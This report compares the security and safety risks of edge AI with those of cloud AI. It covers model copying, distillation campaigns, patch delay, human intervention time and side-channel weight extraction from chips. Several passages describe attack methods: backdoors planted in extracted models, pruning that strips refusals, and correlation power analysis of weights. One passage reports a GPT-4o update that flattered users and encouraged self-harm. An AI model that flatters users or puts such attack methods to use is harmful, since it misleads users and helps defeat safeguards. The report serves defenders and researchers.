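# Security and Safety Risks of Edge AI Compared with Cloud AI

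## What edge AI is and how it is said to differ from cloud AI

Edge AI runs on or near the device that collects the data, such as a phone, a camera, a car, a drone or a factory controller. Cloud AI runs in a data centre under a provider's control, and people and devices reach it over a network. The two differ in where inference happens, the step in which a trained model computes an output from a new input. Training comes earlier and usually happens centrally in both cases. For edge AI, the developer then copies the trained model onto the devices.

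Most of what the developer copies is a file of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as parameters that represent the strength of connections between a model's nodes and are adjusted repeatedly during training. Together with the model's structure, the weights determine the output for a given input, so anyone who has both can run the model on their own hardware for as long as they like. Some developers publish their weights for download, which makes the model open-weight. Others treat the weights as a trade secret, which is harder to protect when every customer has a copy than when the weights stay in one guarded building.

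### One camera, two places to compute

Home security cameras can recognise faces either on the device or in the cloud. Ring, Amazon's camera company, sells a feature named Familiar Faces, which tells owners who is at the door. In written answers posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Ring (2025) said the recognition happens "in the cloud, not on the device". The camera sends its video to Amazon's servers, where software compares the face with the profiles the owner has named and sends an alert to the owner's phone. Ring says it encrypts the face data, limits access to it, and does not train models on it.

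Apple's HomeKit Secure Video does the same job locally. According to Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, a camera that detects motion sends the clip over an encrypted local connection to a home hub, another Apple device in the house. The hub decrypts the video, analyses the frames and matches faces against a stored set, which comes from earlier footage or, if the owner agrees, from the owner's photo library. The hub does most of the processing, so "on or near the device" can include a separate device in the same home.

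Apple's version still uses the cloud. When the hub finds something worth keeping, it encrypts the clip with a new random key and uploads it to iCloud, Apple's storage service, where the face data also goes. End-to-end encryption protects the keys, so the owner's devices can open the clips but Apple cannot. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App* lists new features that include written summaries of camera recordings and a search box for questions such as when a package arrived. Cult of Mac reports that Apple handles these descriptions and searches partly on the device and partly through Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI requests. According to Apple Must's *WWDC 26*, Apple promises that it neither stores nor can read the personal data in those requests. A single camera may therefore have its faces matched in the home while its footage is described in a data centre.

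Mixtures like this are common. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal agency whose guidance supplies the claims examined in the following sections, calls edge AI "often hybrid". Devices process data locally and depend on the cloud for new versions of the model, coordination, telemetry (the logs and readings that devices send back) or help when the local model falls short. Under the agency's definition, a system counts as edge AI mainly because inference and decisions happen locally. Apple offers a programming framework that lets developers use both its on-device model and cloud models such as Claude and Gemini in one app.

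Hybrid systems make the risks of edge and cloud AI harder to compare. If footage leaks from a "local" camera, the thief may have taken it from the hub or from the uploaded copy, and only a theft from the hub is a failure of edge AI.

### The benefits and the four claims

The Cyber Centre says organisations choose edge AI because it responds faster, uses less bandwidth and can keep data in a chosen place or jurisdiction. The device also keeps working when the connection drops, which matters for machines that must act on their own in the middle of a task. Costs may fall, but the agency warns that the buyer then pays for device hardware, energy and the upkeep of the fleet, meaning all the deployed devices that run the same product. It also warns that edge AI does not guarantee privacy.

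Its guidance took effect on 15 July 2026 and sets four challenges against these benefits:

1. Running a model locally can put the model and its data within an attacker's reach.
2. A device that works offline may receive its security fixes late and go unsupervised.
3. The data may end up less private.
4. A machine that acts by itself may do so too quickly for a person to step in.

The agency concludes that together these "can produce a materially different risk profile from cloud AI", especially where devices sit in untrusted surroundings or control physical equipment. It qualifies each claim with "can" or "may" and gives no figures. That is normal for practical advice to security staff, but it leaves open how often each thing happens and how much of it is due to where the model runs.

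The claim about exposure is most directly linked to where the model runs. A camera hub that runs a model must hold its weights in some form, so the weights are in a house that the attacker may own.

When a provider repairs a model in its own data centre, every customer gets the repaired version with the next request. A fleet of edge devices updates one device at a time, and only while each device is switched on and connected. Patch delay is the time between a fix being ready and a given device running it. A provider that runs the model itself can also log requests, look for misuse and block accounts (provider-side monitoring). It cannot do this for a model running on a disconnected device. The guidance attributes late fixes to offline operation, but many edge devices are online nearly all the time. A hub that stays online can install a fix the night it comes out, even though all its inference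 is local.

The privacy claim and the same guidance's recommendation to process sensitive data locally can both be right, because they concern different people who might obtain the data. A camera that processes video locally keeps it from the company that sold the camera, but leaves the video, or traces of it, on a device that a burglar or a hostile ex-partner can take. The agency adds that many devices come with cloud services switched on by default, so data may leave a device even when its owner believes it stays there. That privacy loss comes from the cloud connection and has little to do with local inference.

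Speed matters because a human supervisor needs time to notice a dangerous action, decide what to do, send a command and have it take effect. If this takes longer than the time between the first noticeable sign of the action and the harm, the supervisor cannot prevent the harm. Local inference shortens the time available by removing the trip to a server, which provides the same speed that buyers want. Still, somebody also has to give the machine permission to act without approval. A cloud model with authority over a factory valve would raise much the same concern, though it would act slightly more slowly.

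How far the claims apply also depends on the kind of system. The Cyber Centre uses "edge AI" very broadly, to cover eight families of technique, starting with hand-written if/then rules. A rule-based safety alarm has no weights to steal, but an attacker who changes its trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch does more harm than one who steals a model. At the other end are robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, which the agency believes face the widest range of risks because a corrupted input or tampered model immediately affects how they move.

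### What an attacker can reach

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI in mobile phones, classifies attackers by the part of the system they can access. This classification fits the camera reasonably well.

An input-level attacker controls only what goes into the model. At the front door, this could be someone wearing a printed pattern that causes the software to misidentify them as a resident. Such an input is called an adversarial example, meaning one with a small, deliberate change that people barely notice but that leads the model to a wrong answer. The attacker can stand in front of Ring's camera or Apple's, so running the model in the home instead of the cloud does not remove this threat.

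A model-level attacker gains access to the stored model. On a phone, the model file typically holds the structure, the weights and a specification of inputs and outputs, often with the list of labels, in a recognisable format such as .tflite or .mlmodel. An attacker who copies the file can study the model or reuse it without paying, and one who can alter it can also sabotage it. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts the model from a traffic-sign app, plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off), rebuilds the app and then sticks the trigger on real signs. Copying is easier than sabotage because the attacker can do it on their own device, whereas sabotage requires getting the altered version onto someone else's.

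An execution-level attacker observes or disturbs the computation while it runs. Encrypting the model file does not stop this attacker, because an ordinary device has to decrypt the model to use it, which leaves a decrypted copy in memory. The computation also leaves physical or timing traces, called side channels, such as power use or radio emission, that reveal something about what the chip is working on.

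Two hardware protections are meant for this situation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data secret even from the device's own operating system. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware about which software a machine is running, which a remote server can check before sending the machine a key. Data centres also use both, and researchers have attacked TEEs there and on edge devices.

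Huang and colleagues find that many of the published attacks they catalogue depend on strong assumptions about how the developer deployed the model, and that existing defences offer only partial protection.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In the following sections, white-box access means being able to read a model's structure and weights. Query-only access means being able to send inputs and see outputs, but not read the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data. It would call someone who has copied a model out of a phone but has never seen its training data a "gray-box" attacker.

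### The cloud baseline

Outsiders can normally only query a cloud model, and NIST uses a customer of a cloud AI service as its example of query access. This restricts attackers, but they can still build adversarial examples, test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, extract information about the model, or send inputs chosen to waste its time and energy. They can also craft an adversarial example on a different model whose internals they can read, then try it on the target, because examples that fool one model often fool another. NIST regards these limited-knowledge attacks as the most practical, since they need only the ordinary interface. White-box access makes many attacks easier, but how much easier is an open question.

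Some attacks work regardless of where inference happens. Someone who poisons the training data with doctored examples, for instance, damages the model before it is deployed, whether to a data centre or to a device such as a doorbell.

Outsiders can only query a cloud model, but the provider's engineers and administrators have deeper access, as does an intruder who breaks into the provider's systems. A breach at the provider can also expose a great many customers at once, whereas a stolen hub exposes one household. Such a breach need not involve the model. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, cites a fault in open-source software that ChatGPT depended on, which leaked the names, email addresses and payment details of active users.

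Cloud providers also keep face data. Amazon (2025), answering questions from US Senator Ed Markey, said that it stores the reference data for a named face until the customer deletes it, and that it removes unnamed faces after 30 days. In answer to a similar question, Ring said that it deletes an unnamed profile if the person does not reappear within the customer's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days. On that wording, the profile of a postal worker who visits every week could be kept indefinitely without their consent.

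Owners may not know what data a provider still holds. After Nancy Guthrie's abduction in Arizona in early 2026, the county sheriff said there was no video from her door camera, in part because she had no active subscription. Days later the FBI released footage of an armed, masked person on her doorstep. Riddle and Liedtke (2026) reported in *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected* that the bureau's director said investigators had pulled the footage from "residual data located in backend systems". The camera was apparently a Google Nest. A specialist at Consumer Reports told Riddle and Liedtke that Google routinely deletes non-subscribers' video, but that it can be recovered until other data overwrites it.

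The case of the surviving footage is about storage, which is a separate choice from whether inference runs at the edge or in the cloud. Apple's hub recognises faces at home but still uploads the clips. The owner's control of the encryption keys protects those clips from a curious employee.

### "Edge devices" that run no AI

Most of the alarming statistics about "edge devices" do not concern edge AI. In network security, the edge is the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US cyber security agency CISA issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives as examples load balancers, firewalls, routers and the VPN gateways that let staff connect from outside. There is a small overlap with edge AI. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies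 to replace unsupported edge devices*, the related order to federal agencies also covers "IoT edge devices", meaning internet-connected equipment such as sensors.

SecurityWeek reports from the 2025 edition of Verizon's annual data breach study that edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets where attackers exploited a software flaw, up from 3% a year earlier. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of those flaws during the year. The affected products came from firms such as Ivanti, Fortinet, SonicWall and Citrix. These figures are a good reason to patch firewalls, but they don't measure how quickly cameras with face-recognition models receive updates or how often attackers break into them.

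## What can be inferred from access, connection and time

Some of the arguments against edge AI follow from its design and don't depend on statistics. The device holds a copy of the model, may be out of contact with its maker, and acts without waiting for a server. These facts partly support the Cyber Centre's claims, but each inference has gaps that are easy to miss.

### Copying and recall

A provider that runs a model in its own data centre controls all access to it. Besides monitoring use and blocking accounts, the provider can limit the rate of requests, update the safeguards or shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to restrict access to the most capable systems. None of this works on a downloaded copy. The holder can query that copy day and night without an account, paying only for hardware and electricity. They can also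 retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and the new version flattered users and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, which would make it harder to find, but existing copies would keep working. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs don't help much either, because they are separate software and whoever holds the model can leave them switched off.

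All this applies to a copy that has escaped the maker's control. If a camera hub in a customer's house still runs its maker's software, the maker can update it, collect its logs and cancel its credentials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends remote wiping for lost or stolen devices and, where feasible, encrypting the model separately for each device, so that a file copied from one is useless on another. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* points out that an attacker can still steal the weights from a compromised process while it holds them decrypted. An attacker who has the device may therefore still need to do a good deal of work to get the model, and only experiments can show how much.

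A model's abilities can be copied even if its weights never leave the data centre. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which requires only query access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would probably have achieved little. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which showed repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It could not have seen these patterns if the laboratories had been querying a stolen copy of the weights. However, new accounts replaced those it banned, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts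 at once.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the same month, describes operators who extracted its models' protected reasoning, the working notes that OpenAI withholds from the final answer. The operators did this by manipulating the conversation, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

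Providers can limit distillation, but doing so can cost them revenue. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack, and turned away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). In tests described in the same article, a copy trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. These are Anthropic's figures about its own defences, and they can't include distillers it failed to notice.

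Hosting a model therefore makes copying it slower, more expensive and less exact. An attacker who distils the model gets an imitation, while one who steals the file gets the original weights in a single transfer. This difference is probably smaller for the narrow models in many edge devices. A model that only distinguishes parcels from cats has far less behaviour to imitate than Claude, so an attacker should need far fewer queries.

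### When the weights are already public

Weight theft is a weak argument against edge AI when the device runs an open-weight model, because anyone can already download the weights. The exception is a model that a company has fine-tuned on its own data, since the altered weights are not public. Apart from theft, the exposure claim rests on tampering and lost monitoring, neither of which depends entirely on where the model runs.

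To tamper with a model on someone else's device, an attacker still has to get the altered version onto it. Public weights let the attacker build and test a backdoor privately beforehand, but they help equally against a cloud service that runs the same model. Some providers also let customers change a hosted model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes levels of access, from fully closed models, through apps and programming interfaces, to hosted fine-tuning and downloadable weights. Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have shown tampering attacks through fine-tuning services, without access to the weights. Such tampering usually changes only the attacker's own version, whereas an altered file on a hub changes what the hub's owner gets.

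*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five distinctive properties of open-weight models. The last two are that the developer cannot withdraw access and cannot monitor or moderate use. The developer loses both abilities when it publishes the weights. A company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, but a customer it blocks can download the model and keep using it. Running the same model on one more camera gives that person nothing they could not already get.

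The organisation that deploys the cameras cannot see what they are doing while they are offline. It can recover some of this visibility if the devices store their logs and send them when the connection returns, as the Cyber Centre advises. Those logs are good enough for an investigation but arrive too late to help stop an attack in progress.

Compressing a model can create risks wherever it runs, though people tend to blame these risks, too, on the edge. Phones and cameras have little memory, so developers shrink models to fit. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can weaken a language model's safeguards. Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least for general language ability, and these can include the ones that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 32. If an attacker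 uses a hardware fault to flip one bit of a 32-bit weight, the value often barely changes, but in a 4-bit weight the same flip can change the value by half or reverse its sign. These are reasons to test the compressed model as well as the original. They apply equally when a provider compresses a model to save money in its data centre, but not when a factory server has enough memory for the full model.

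### How long a fix takes to reach a fleet

A simple model makes the claim about late patches precise. Suppose that each device contacts its maker's server at random moments, on average once every τ days, and installs any waiting patches. In a short interval Δt, the chance of contact is Δt/τ, so the chance of no contact is 1 − Δt/τ. A device is still unpatched t days after a patch is released only if it has made no contact in any of the t/Δt intervals since then. The probability of this is (1 − Δt/τ)^(t/Δt), which approaches e^(−t/τ) as Δt shrinks.

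Some devices never update, because the owner has blocked updates, say, or the hardware has no room for the new version. If s is their share of the fleet, the share still unpatched after time t is

U(t) = s + (1 − s)e^(−t/τ)

In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cameras, 5% never update and the rest check in every 14 days on average. A week after the fix comes out, about 63% are still unpatched. After 30 days, about 16% of the fleet, or 16,100 cameras, is still unpatched. The table keeps s, the share that never updates, at 5% and varies the average check-in interval.

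| Mean interval between check-ins (τ) | Unpatched after 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 14 days | 62.6% | 16.1% | 5.2% |
| 144 days | 95.5% | 82.1% | 55.8% |

The 144-day figure comes from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), which uses the same exponential curve for software patches in general. Lohn and Jackson chose the value to match evidence that, for about half of all vulnerabilities, half of the patching happens within about 100 days. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) also uses an exponential curve, for the delay before users install an update. The exponential shape therefore has some precedent, but the right values for edge AI need to be measured.

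The fleet in the top row does all its inference locally, as the others do, yet after a week almost the only unpatched devices left in it are those that will never update. Late patching therefore comes from poor connection (a large τ) and poor upkeep (a large s), and a device can have either problem wherever its model runs. If a camera sends its video to the cloud for analysis, its model can be updated there without this delay, but its firmware updates still spread through the fleet along the same kind of curve.

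Devices that never update account for a disproportionate share of the exposure. In the 14-day fleet, they make up most of the unpatched devices after about 41 days. Over a year, these 5,000 cameras accumulate about 1.8 million unprotected device-days, compared with 1.3 million for the other 95,000 combined. More frequent check-ins would not reduce the exposure of the 5,000.

*Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023), a study of Java software, hints at how persistent such a remainder can be. It followed flaws in shared code libraries and found that only about 9% ever disappeared from the latest versions of all the libraries that depended on them. Maintainers of those libraries must choose to upgrade, so the figure doesn't carry over to cameras that update themselves. Open-weight models are a closer comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management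 Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers decide to adopt it, whereas the host of a proprietary model can roll out a fix to everyone.

The formula's estimates can be wrong for three reasons. First, it assumes that devices check in at random. If the 14-day cameras checked in on a strict, staggered schedule instead, every camera that updates would have the fix by day 14, leaving 5% unpatched rather than the 40% the formula gives. Second, it treats devices as independent, but they also go offline together, such as when a ship leaves port or a site loses power. Third, it counts time only from when the maker has a fix ready for its own product, so it omits delays further up the supply chain. *Aftershock* (2026) found delays of months for Linux fixes on their way to Google's Pixel phones.

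Microsoft suggests handling devices that drop out of contact by treating the release of weights and keys to a device as "a renewable lease". The device must keep supplying fresh evidence that it is in an approved state, or it loses access. With a 30-day lease, none of the 16,100 cameras in the invented fleet still unpatched on day 30 would be running the model. But about 11,100 of those are sound cameras that would have updated eventually, and the lease would shut them down only because they were offline. A buyer who chose edge AI so that it would work without a connection may not accept that.

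### One switch for everyone

A cloud provider has no such curve for the model itself, but switching models centrally still takes some time at a large scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable for the GPT-4o update. The company began the rollout on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The full return to the old version started on Monday and took around 24 hours, which would be remarkably quick for a fleet of edge devices.

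But the same switch had delivered the faulty model to all of ChatGPT's users within two days. In the 14-day fleet, if the maker noticed and withdrew a bad update after three days, about 18% of the cameras would already have it. Slow spread therefore limits how many cameras a bad update reaches, although it also delays good updates. The affected cameras would wait another 14 days on average for the repair, or longer if the update had broken the part of the software that fetches updates.

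Providers can deliberately imitate the slow spread by releasing an update to a few customers first. This works only if they measure the right thing. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and gave that result more weight than the doubts of some of its own expert testers.

This kind of failure depends more on connection than on location. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to classify each visitor as a person or a bot. The machines in its network receive a new list of the model's input features every few minutes. On 18 November 2025 a database change doubled the list's size, pushing it past a fixed limit of 200 features, and the software that read it crashed. Websites across the network began showing errors at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything had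 recovered by 17:06. No attacker was involved. In the formula, Cloudflare had a τ of minutes and an s near zero. Both values are desirable for security, but they also meant that the bad file reached every machine. An edge fleet with equally good connections could fail in the same way.

### Whether a person has time to step in

A supervisor can prevent a harm only if the first noticeable sign of the dangerous action appears early enough for the supervisor's command to take effect before the harm occurs.

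A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in 2 seconds. If the first sign that it will not brake for a pedestrian comes 28 metres from the pedestrian, the supervisor has 2 seconds to react and stop the car. Experiments are needed to measure how long people actually take, but some errors clearly leave too little time for anyone to intervene.

A cloud model's slower response would usually not give the person more time to react. Suppose the trip to the server and back takes a tenth of a second, and the model wrongly orders a swerve. The swerve and the collision both happen a tenth of a second later than they would with a local model, so the interval between them stays the same. If the danger is that the car fails to brake, the server makes things slightly worse, because when the model gets the answer right, the brakes come on a tenth of a second later and the car travels another 1.4 metres first.

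The network delay still gives an extra tenth of a second to a supervisor who can already tell, while the request is travelling, that the machine is about to go wrong. Delays can also add up over a sequence of actions. A robot arm that makes 50 moves and waits a tenth of a second for the server before each one takes 5 seconds longer, and a person might well use that time to intervene. But if the delay makes the arm safe, its designer can program the same pause into a local model and choose its length.

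Other changes give a supervisor much more time. At 20 km/h, travelling the same 28 metres takes 5 seconds. A designer can also require a person's approval before an irreversible action, so that the time to intervene doesn't start running out until that person agrees. Microsoft recommends putting a fixed set of rules between the model and the machinery to restrict which actions the model can take and how often. The Cyber Centre asks for emergency stops and valves that spring back to a safe position. Both work independently of the AI, and the valves also work without a supervisor. All of these measures are available for both edge and cloud AI.

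### When the link goes down

Where the model runs does matter when there would be time to intervene but the connection has failed. A delivery robot might be rolling slowly towards a canal, 20 seconds from the edge, while its remote supervisor needs 5 seconds to stop it. She can easily do so over a working link, but if the link fails she can neither see the danger nor send the command. If the model runs on the robot, the robot continues into the water. This is the strongest form of the Cyber Centre's concern about autonomy, and it does not depend on the robot's speed.

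If the model runs in the cloud, the same failure cuts the robot off from both its commands and its supervisor. Safety then depends on how the builder designed the robot to respond. A robot that brakes when commands stop arriving will halt short of the canal, but one that keeps carrying out its last command will roll in. Stopping can also be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors can fall on people below, and a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard.

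A builder can make an edge machine stop when it loses contact too, by having it expect a regular signal from the supervisor. Its advantage over a cloud-run machine is that it still has its model, so it can look for a lay-by or a clear patch of ground, while a machine that has lost its server must rely on whatever simple routine is on board. But the edge machine then depends on the network, and independence from the network may have been the reason for buying it. For example, an operator who wants a drone to finish its survey beyond radio range cannot also have it land whenever it loses the signal.

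All of this assumes that the supervisor is remote. A worker standing beside a robot arm can press a stop button wired to its power supply, and the button works without an internet connection. Remote supervision is more exposed because an attacker with a radio jammer can choose when the link fails. If the machine stops when it loses the signal, the jamming is a nuisance, or a hazard if the machine stops in a dangerous place. An edge machine that keeps running would be unsupervised at the time most useful to the attacker.

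## Experiments that try to read a model out of running hardware

Even when a maker has encrypted the model file and closed the ports used to read a device's storage, an attacker can still recover the weights through side channels. Since 2019, researchers have used power use and radio emissions to recover complete small networks from simple chips, and hundreds or thousands of weights from the stronger processors in robots and smart cameras. A study from November 2026 suggests that stealing a whole modern network this way is much harder than the earlier results implied.

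### How an attacker tests a guess

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. A chip can't add a long list in one go, so it keeps a running total, or partial sum:

z(i+1) = w(i)x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

Here x(i) is an input, w(i) is the secret weight that multiplies it, and z(i) is the running total. The chip writes each new total into a storage cell. The power this takes depends on how many of the new total's binary digits are ones or, on other chips, on how many digits flip between the old total and the new one.

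An attacker who knows the inputs can guess the value of a weight, calculate the totals it would produce, and predict how power use would vary between inputs. The attacker repeats this for every possible value and keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the measured power. Cryptographers call this method correlation power analysis and use it to extract secret keys from devices such as smart cards.

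Suppose the secret weight is 3, the attacker has narrowed it down to 1, 3 or 5, and the power depends on the number of ones in the product's binary form. For an input of 5, the true product is 15 (1111, four ones). A weight of 1 would give 5 (101, two ones), and a weight of 5 would give 25 (11001, three ones). The table shows these counts for four inputs, next to invented measurements with a little noise.

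| Input | Ones if the weight is 1 | Ones if it is 3 | Ones if it is 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.29 | 0.99 | −0.11 | |

The correct weight scores highest by a wide margin. A guess of 6 would have scored the same, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many are ones. Checking the next total as well usually breaks such a tie.

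Once the attacker has the first weight, the only unknown in the next total is the second weight, so the attacker can guess the weights one at a time. This makes the attack feasible because a 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values. Guessing nine weights one after another takes fewer than 600,000 tries, while guessing them all together could take up to 2^144.

The attacker also needs to know the network's layers and how they connect. This structure is often public, and it leaks more readily than the weights do. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) used a $3 sensor to measure the magnetic field around a graphics processor's power cable, and worked out the detailed structure of networks from it.

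### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) were the first to recover a network's weights this way. They attacked two microcontrollers, the small low-power processors found in wearables and home gadgets, by holding a probe near the chip while it processed inputs they supplied. These chips do one thing at a time, so each neuron's multiplications form a distinct pattern in a recording of a single run (a trace), and the researchers could count the neurons by eye. They could also tell from the timing which function the network applied after each sum. On the simpler chip, one common function took about 6 microseconds and another averaged 189.

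They then used correlation analysis to recover the weights. Their copy of a network that reads handwritten digits had an accuracy of 98.15%, against 98.16% for the original. Their copy of a seven-layer image classifier, made from about 50,000 traces, reached 78.11%, against 78.47%. Batina and colleagues concluded that the effort grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They also argued that weights can be easier to steal than cryptographic keys, because a slightly inaccurate weight still works, while a key with one wrong digit is useless.

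Graphics processors are harder to attack because they run many calculations at once and the signals overlap. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked the graphics processor in Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. They first studied an identical board running weights they had chosen, to learn where in the trace each weight appears. They then spent 10 days recording traces of the target, and needed at most 20 million to recover 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image network.

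EfficientNet has millions of parameters, and recovering each one took about six minutes of computing after the recording. At that rate, a million would take more than 11 years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many. Horvath and colleagues judged full extraction beyond their own resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. Nvidia acknowledged their finding and recommended that users prevent physical access. A company that sells its cameras to the public can't follow that advice, because the attacker may be a customer.

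In March 2026, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, published a more efficient attack in *Kraken*. They noticed that a graphics processor runs calculations in groups of 32 that use the same weights at the same moment. They predicted the power use of the whole group, whereas BarraCUDA predicted the power use of a single calculation and treated the rest as noise. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another, both far below the millions BarraCUDA needed on the Jetson Nano. But the attack only worked with specially chosen inputs. The chip combines four weights in each step, so the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight.

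Kraken also describes a test in which an antenna was placed behind glass, one metre from a desktop graphics card running a small language model. The test assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in each of three parts of the model and was trying to find the eighth from 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. So some information about the weights does reach an antenna a metre away, as can information about a user's prompts, which is a privacy problem. This is still a very long way from stealing the model's billion or so weights. Kraken describes exploiting the leak as "not yet practical" and says that metal shielding would stop it.

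| Experiment | Device | Attacker's access | Traces | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN | ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller | Probe at the chip, known inputs | About 50,000 | A seven-layer network, almost as accurate as the original |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | Probe at the board, heatsink off, known inputs | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe at the board, heatsink off, known inputs | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters from one layer |
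| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe at the chip, chosen inputs | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | 288 weights, the whole first layer |
| Kraken | RTX 4090 desktop card | Antenna 1 metre away | 2 million | One weight identified and two narrowed down, given the seven before each |

### Why depth makes the attack harder

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that this table shows steady progress, or that recovering whole networks only requires more traces and more computing. The team behind it includes contributors to all three earlier papers.

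Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with impossibly good equipment, who sees exactly how many bits flip at every partial sum, without noise. Earlier work on graphics processors had mostly attacked the first layer or two, and BarraCUDA's target had random weights. Qaiss and colleagues attacked every layer of trained networks, and any mistakes the attacker made in one layer carried forward into later ones.

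A simple 8-layer network took about 5,000 of these perfect traces, and VGG-11, an older 11-layer image network, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the paper's count, 200,000 traces were not enough, and that one attempt cost more than $5,000 in computing. By comparison, the same kind of simulated attack extracts the full key of AES, the standard encryption cipher, from fewer than ten traces.

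These figures are for a copy that matches the original's accuracy. Recovering the exact weights is harder still, and even 150,000 perfect traces were not enough to do so for the 8-layer network.

Depth seems to matter much more than size. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and VGG-11 has 9.7 million, so the extra 10 layers are the likelier cause of the difference. Within VGG-11, about 500 traces were enough for a good approximation of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. That is close to doubling with each layer, and does not fit CSI NN's conclusion that effort grows in proportion to size. (Qaiss and colleagues also list CSI NN among the attacks that recovered only a few weights, which is hard to square with the accuracies it reports for whole networks.)

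One cause is rounding. The simulated networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of significant digits. As a decimal example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, the input is 2, and the attacker is choosing between weights of 0.412 and 0.413. The products are 0.824 and 0.826. If the running total is 0.1, the new totals are 0.924 and 0.926, which the attacker can tell apart. If it is 51.3, both new totals round to 52.1 and the two weights leave identical traces.

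Later weights in a sum are harder to determine because the running total tends to grow as the chip adds more products. For the second weight, the correct value and its nearest neighbour give the same total about half the time, and towards the end of a long sum they almost always do. More traces help only if some input produces different totals for the two values.

The other cause is that data become less varied as they pass through a network. A cipher scrambles its input so that every step looks random, which gives an attacker many different values to correlate. An image classifier instead discards detail until thousands of different photographs all produce the answer "cat". Many networks also replace every negative value with zero between layers, so a weight deep in the network may be multiplied by the same few inputs repeatedly, however many traces the attacker collects.

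Attackers can work around some of this. Earlier studies usually used random noise as input, which gave poor results in deep layers, while real photographs did much better. An image network also applies the same weight at many places in the picture. When the attacker picked the place with the most varied inputs, the attack on VGG-11 succeeded where it had previously failed, but the attack on ResNet-18 still failed.

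### Why an approximate copy is easier

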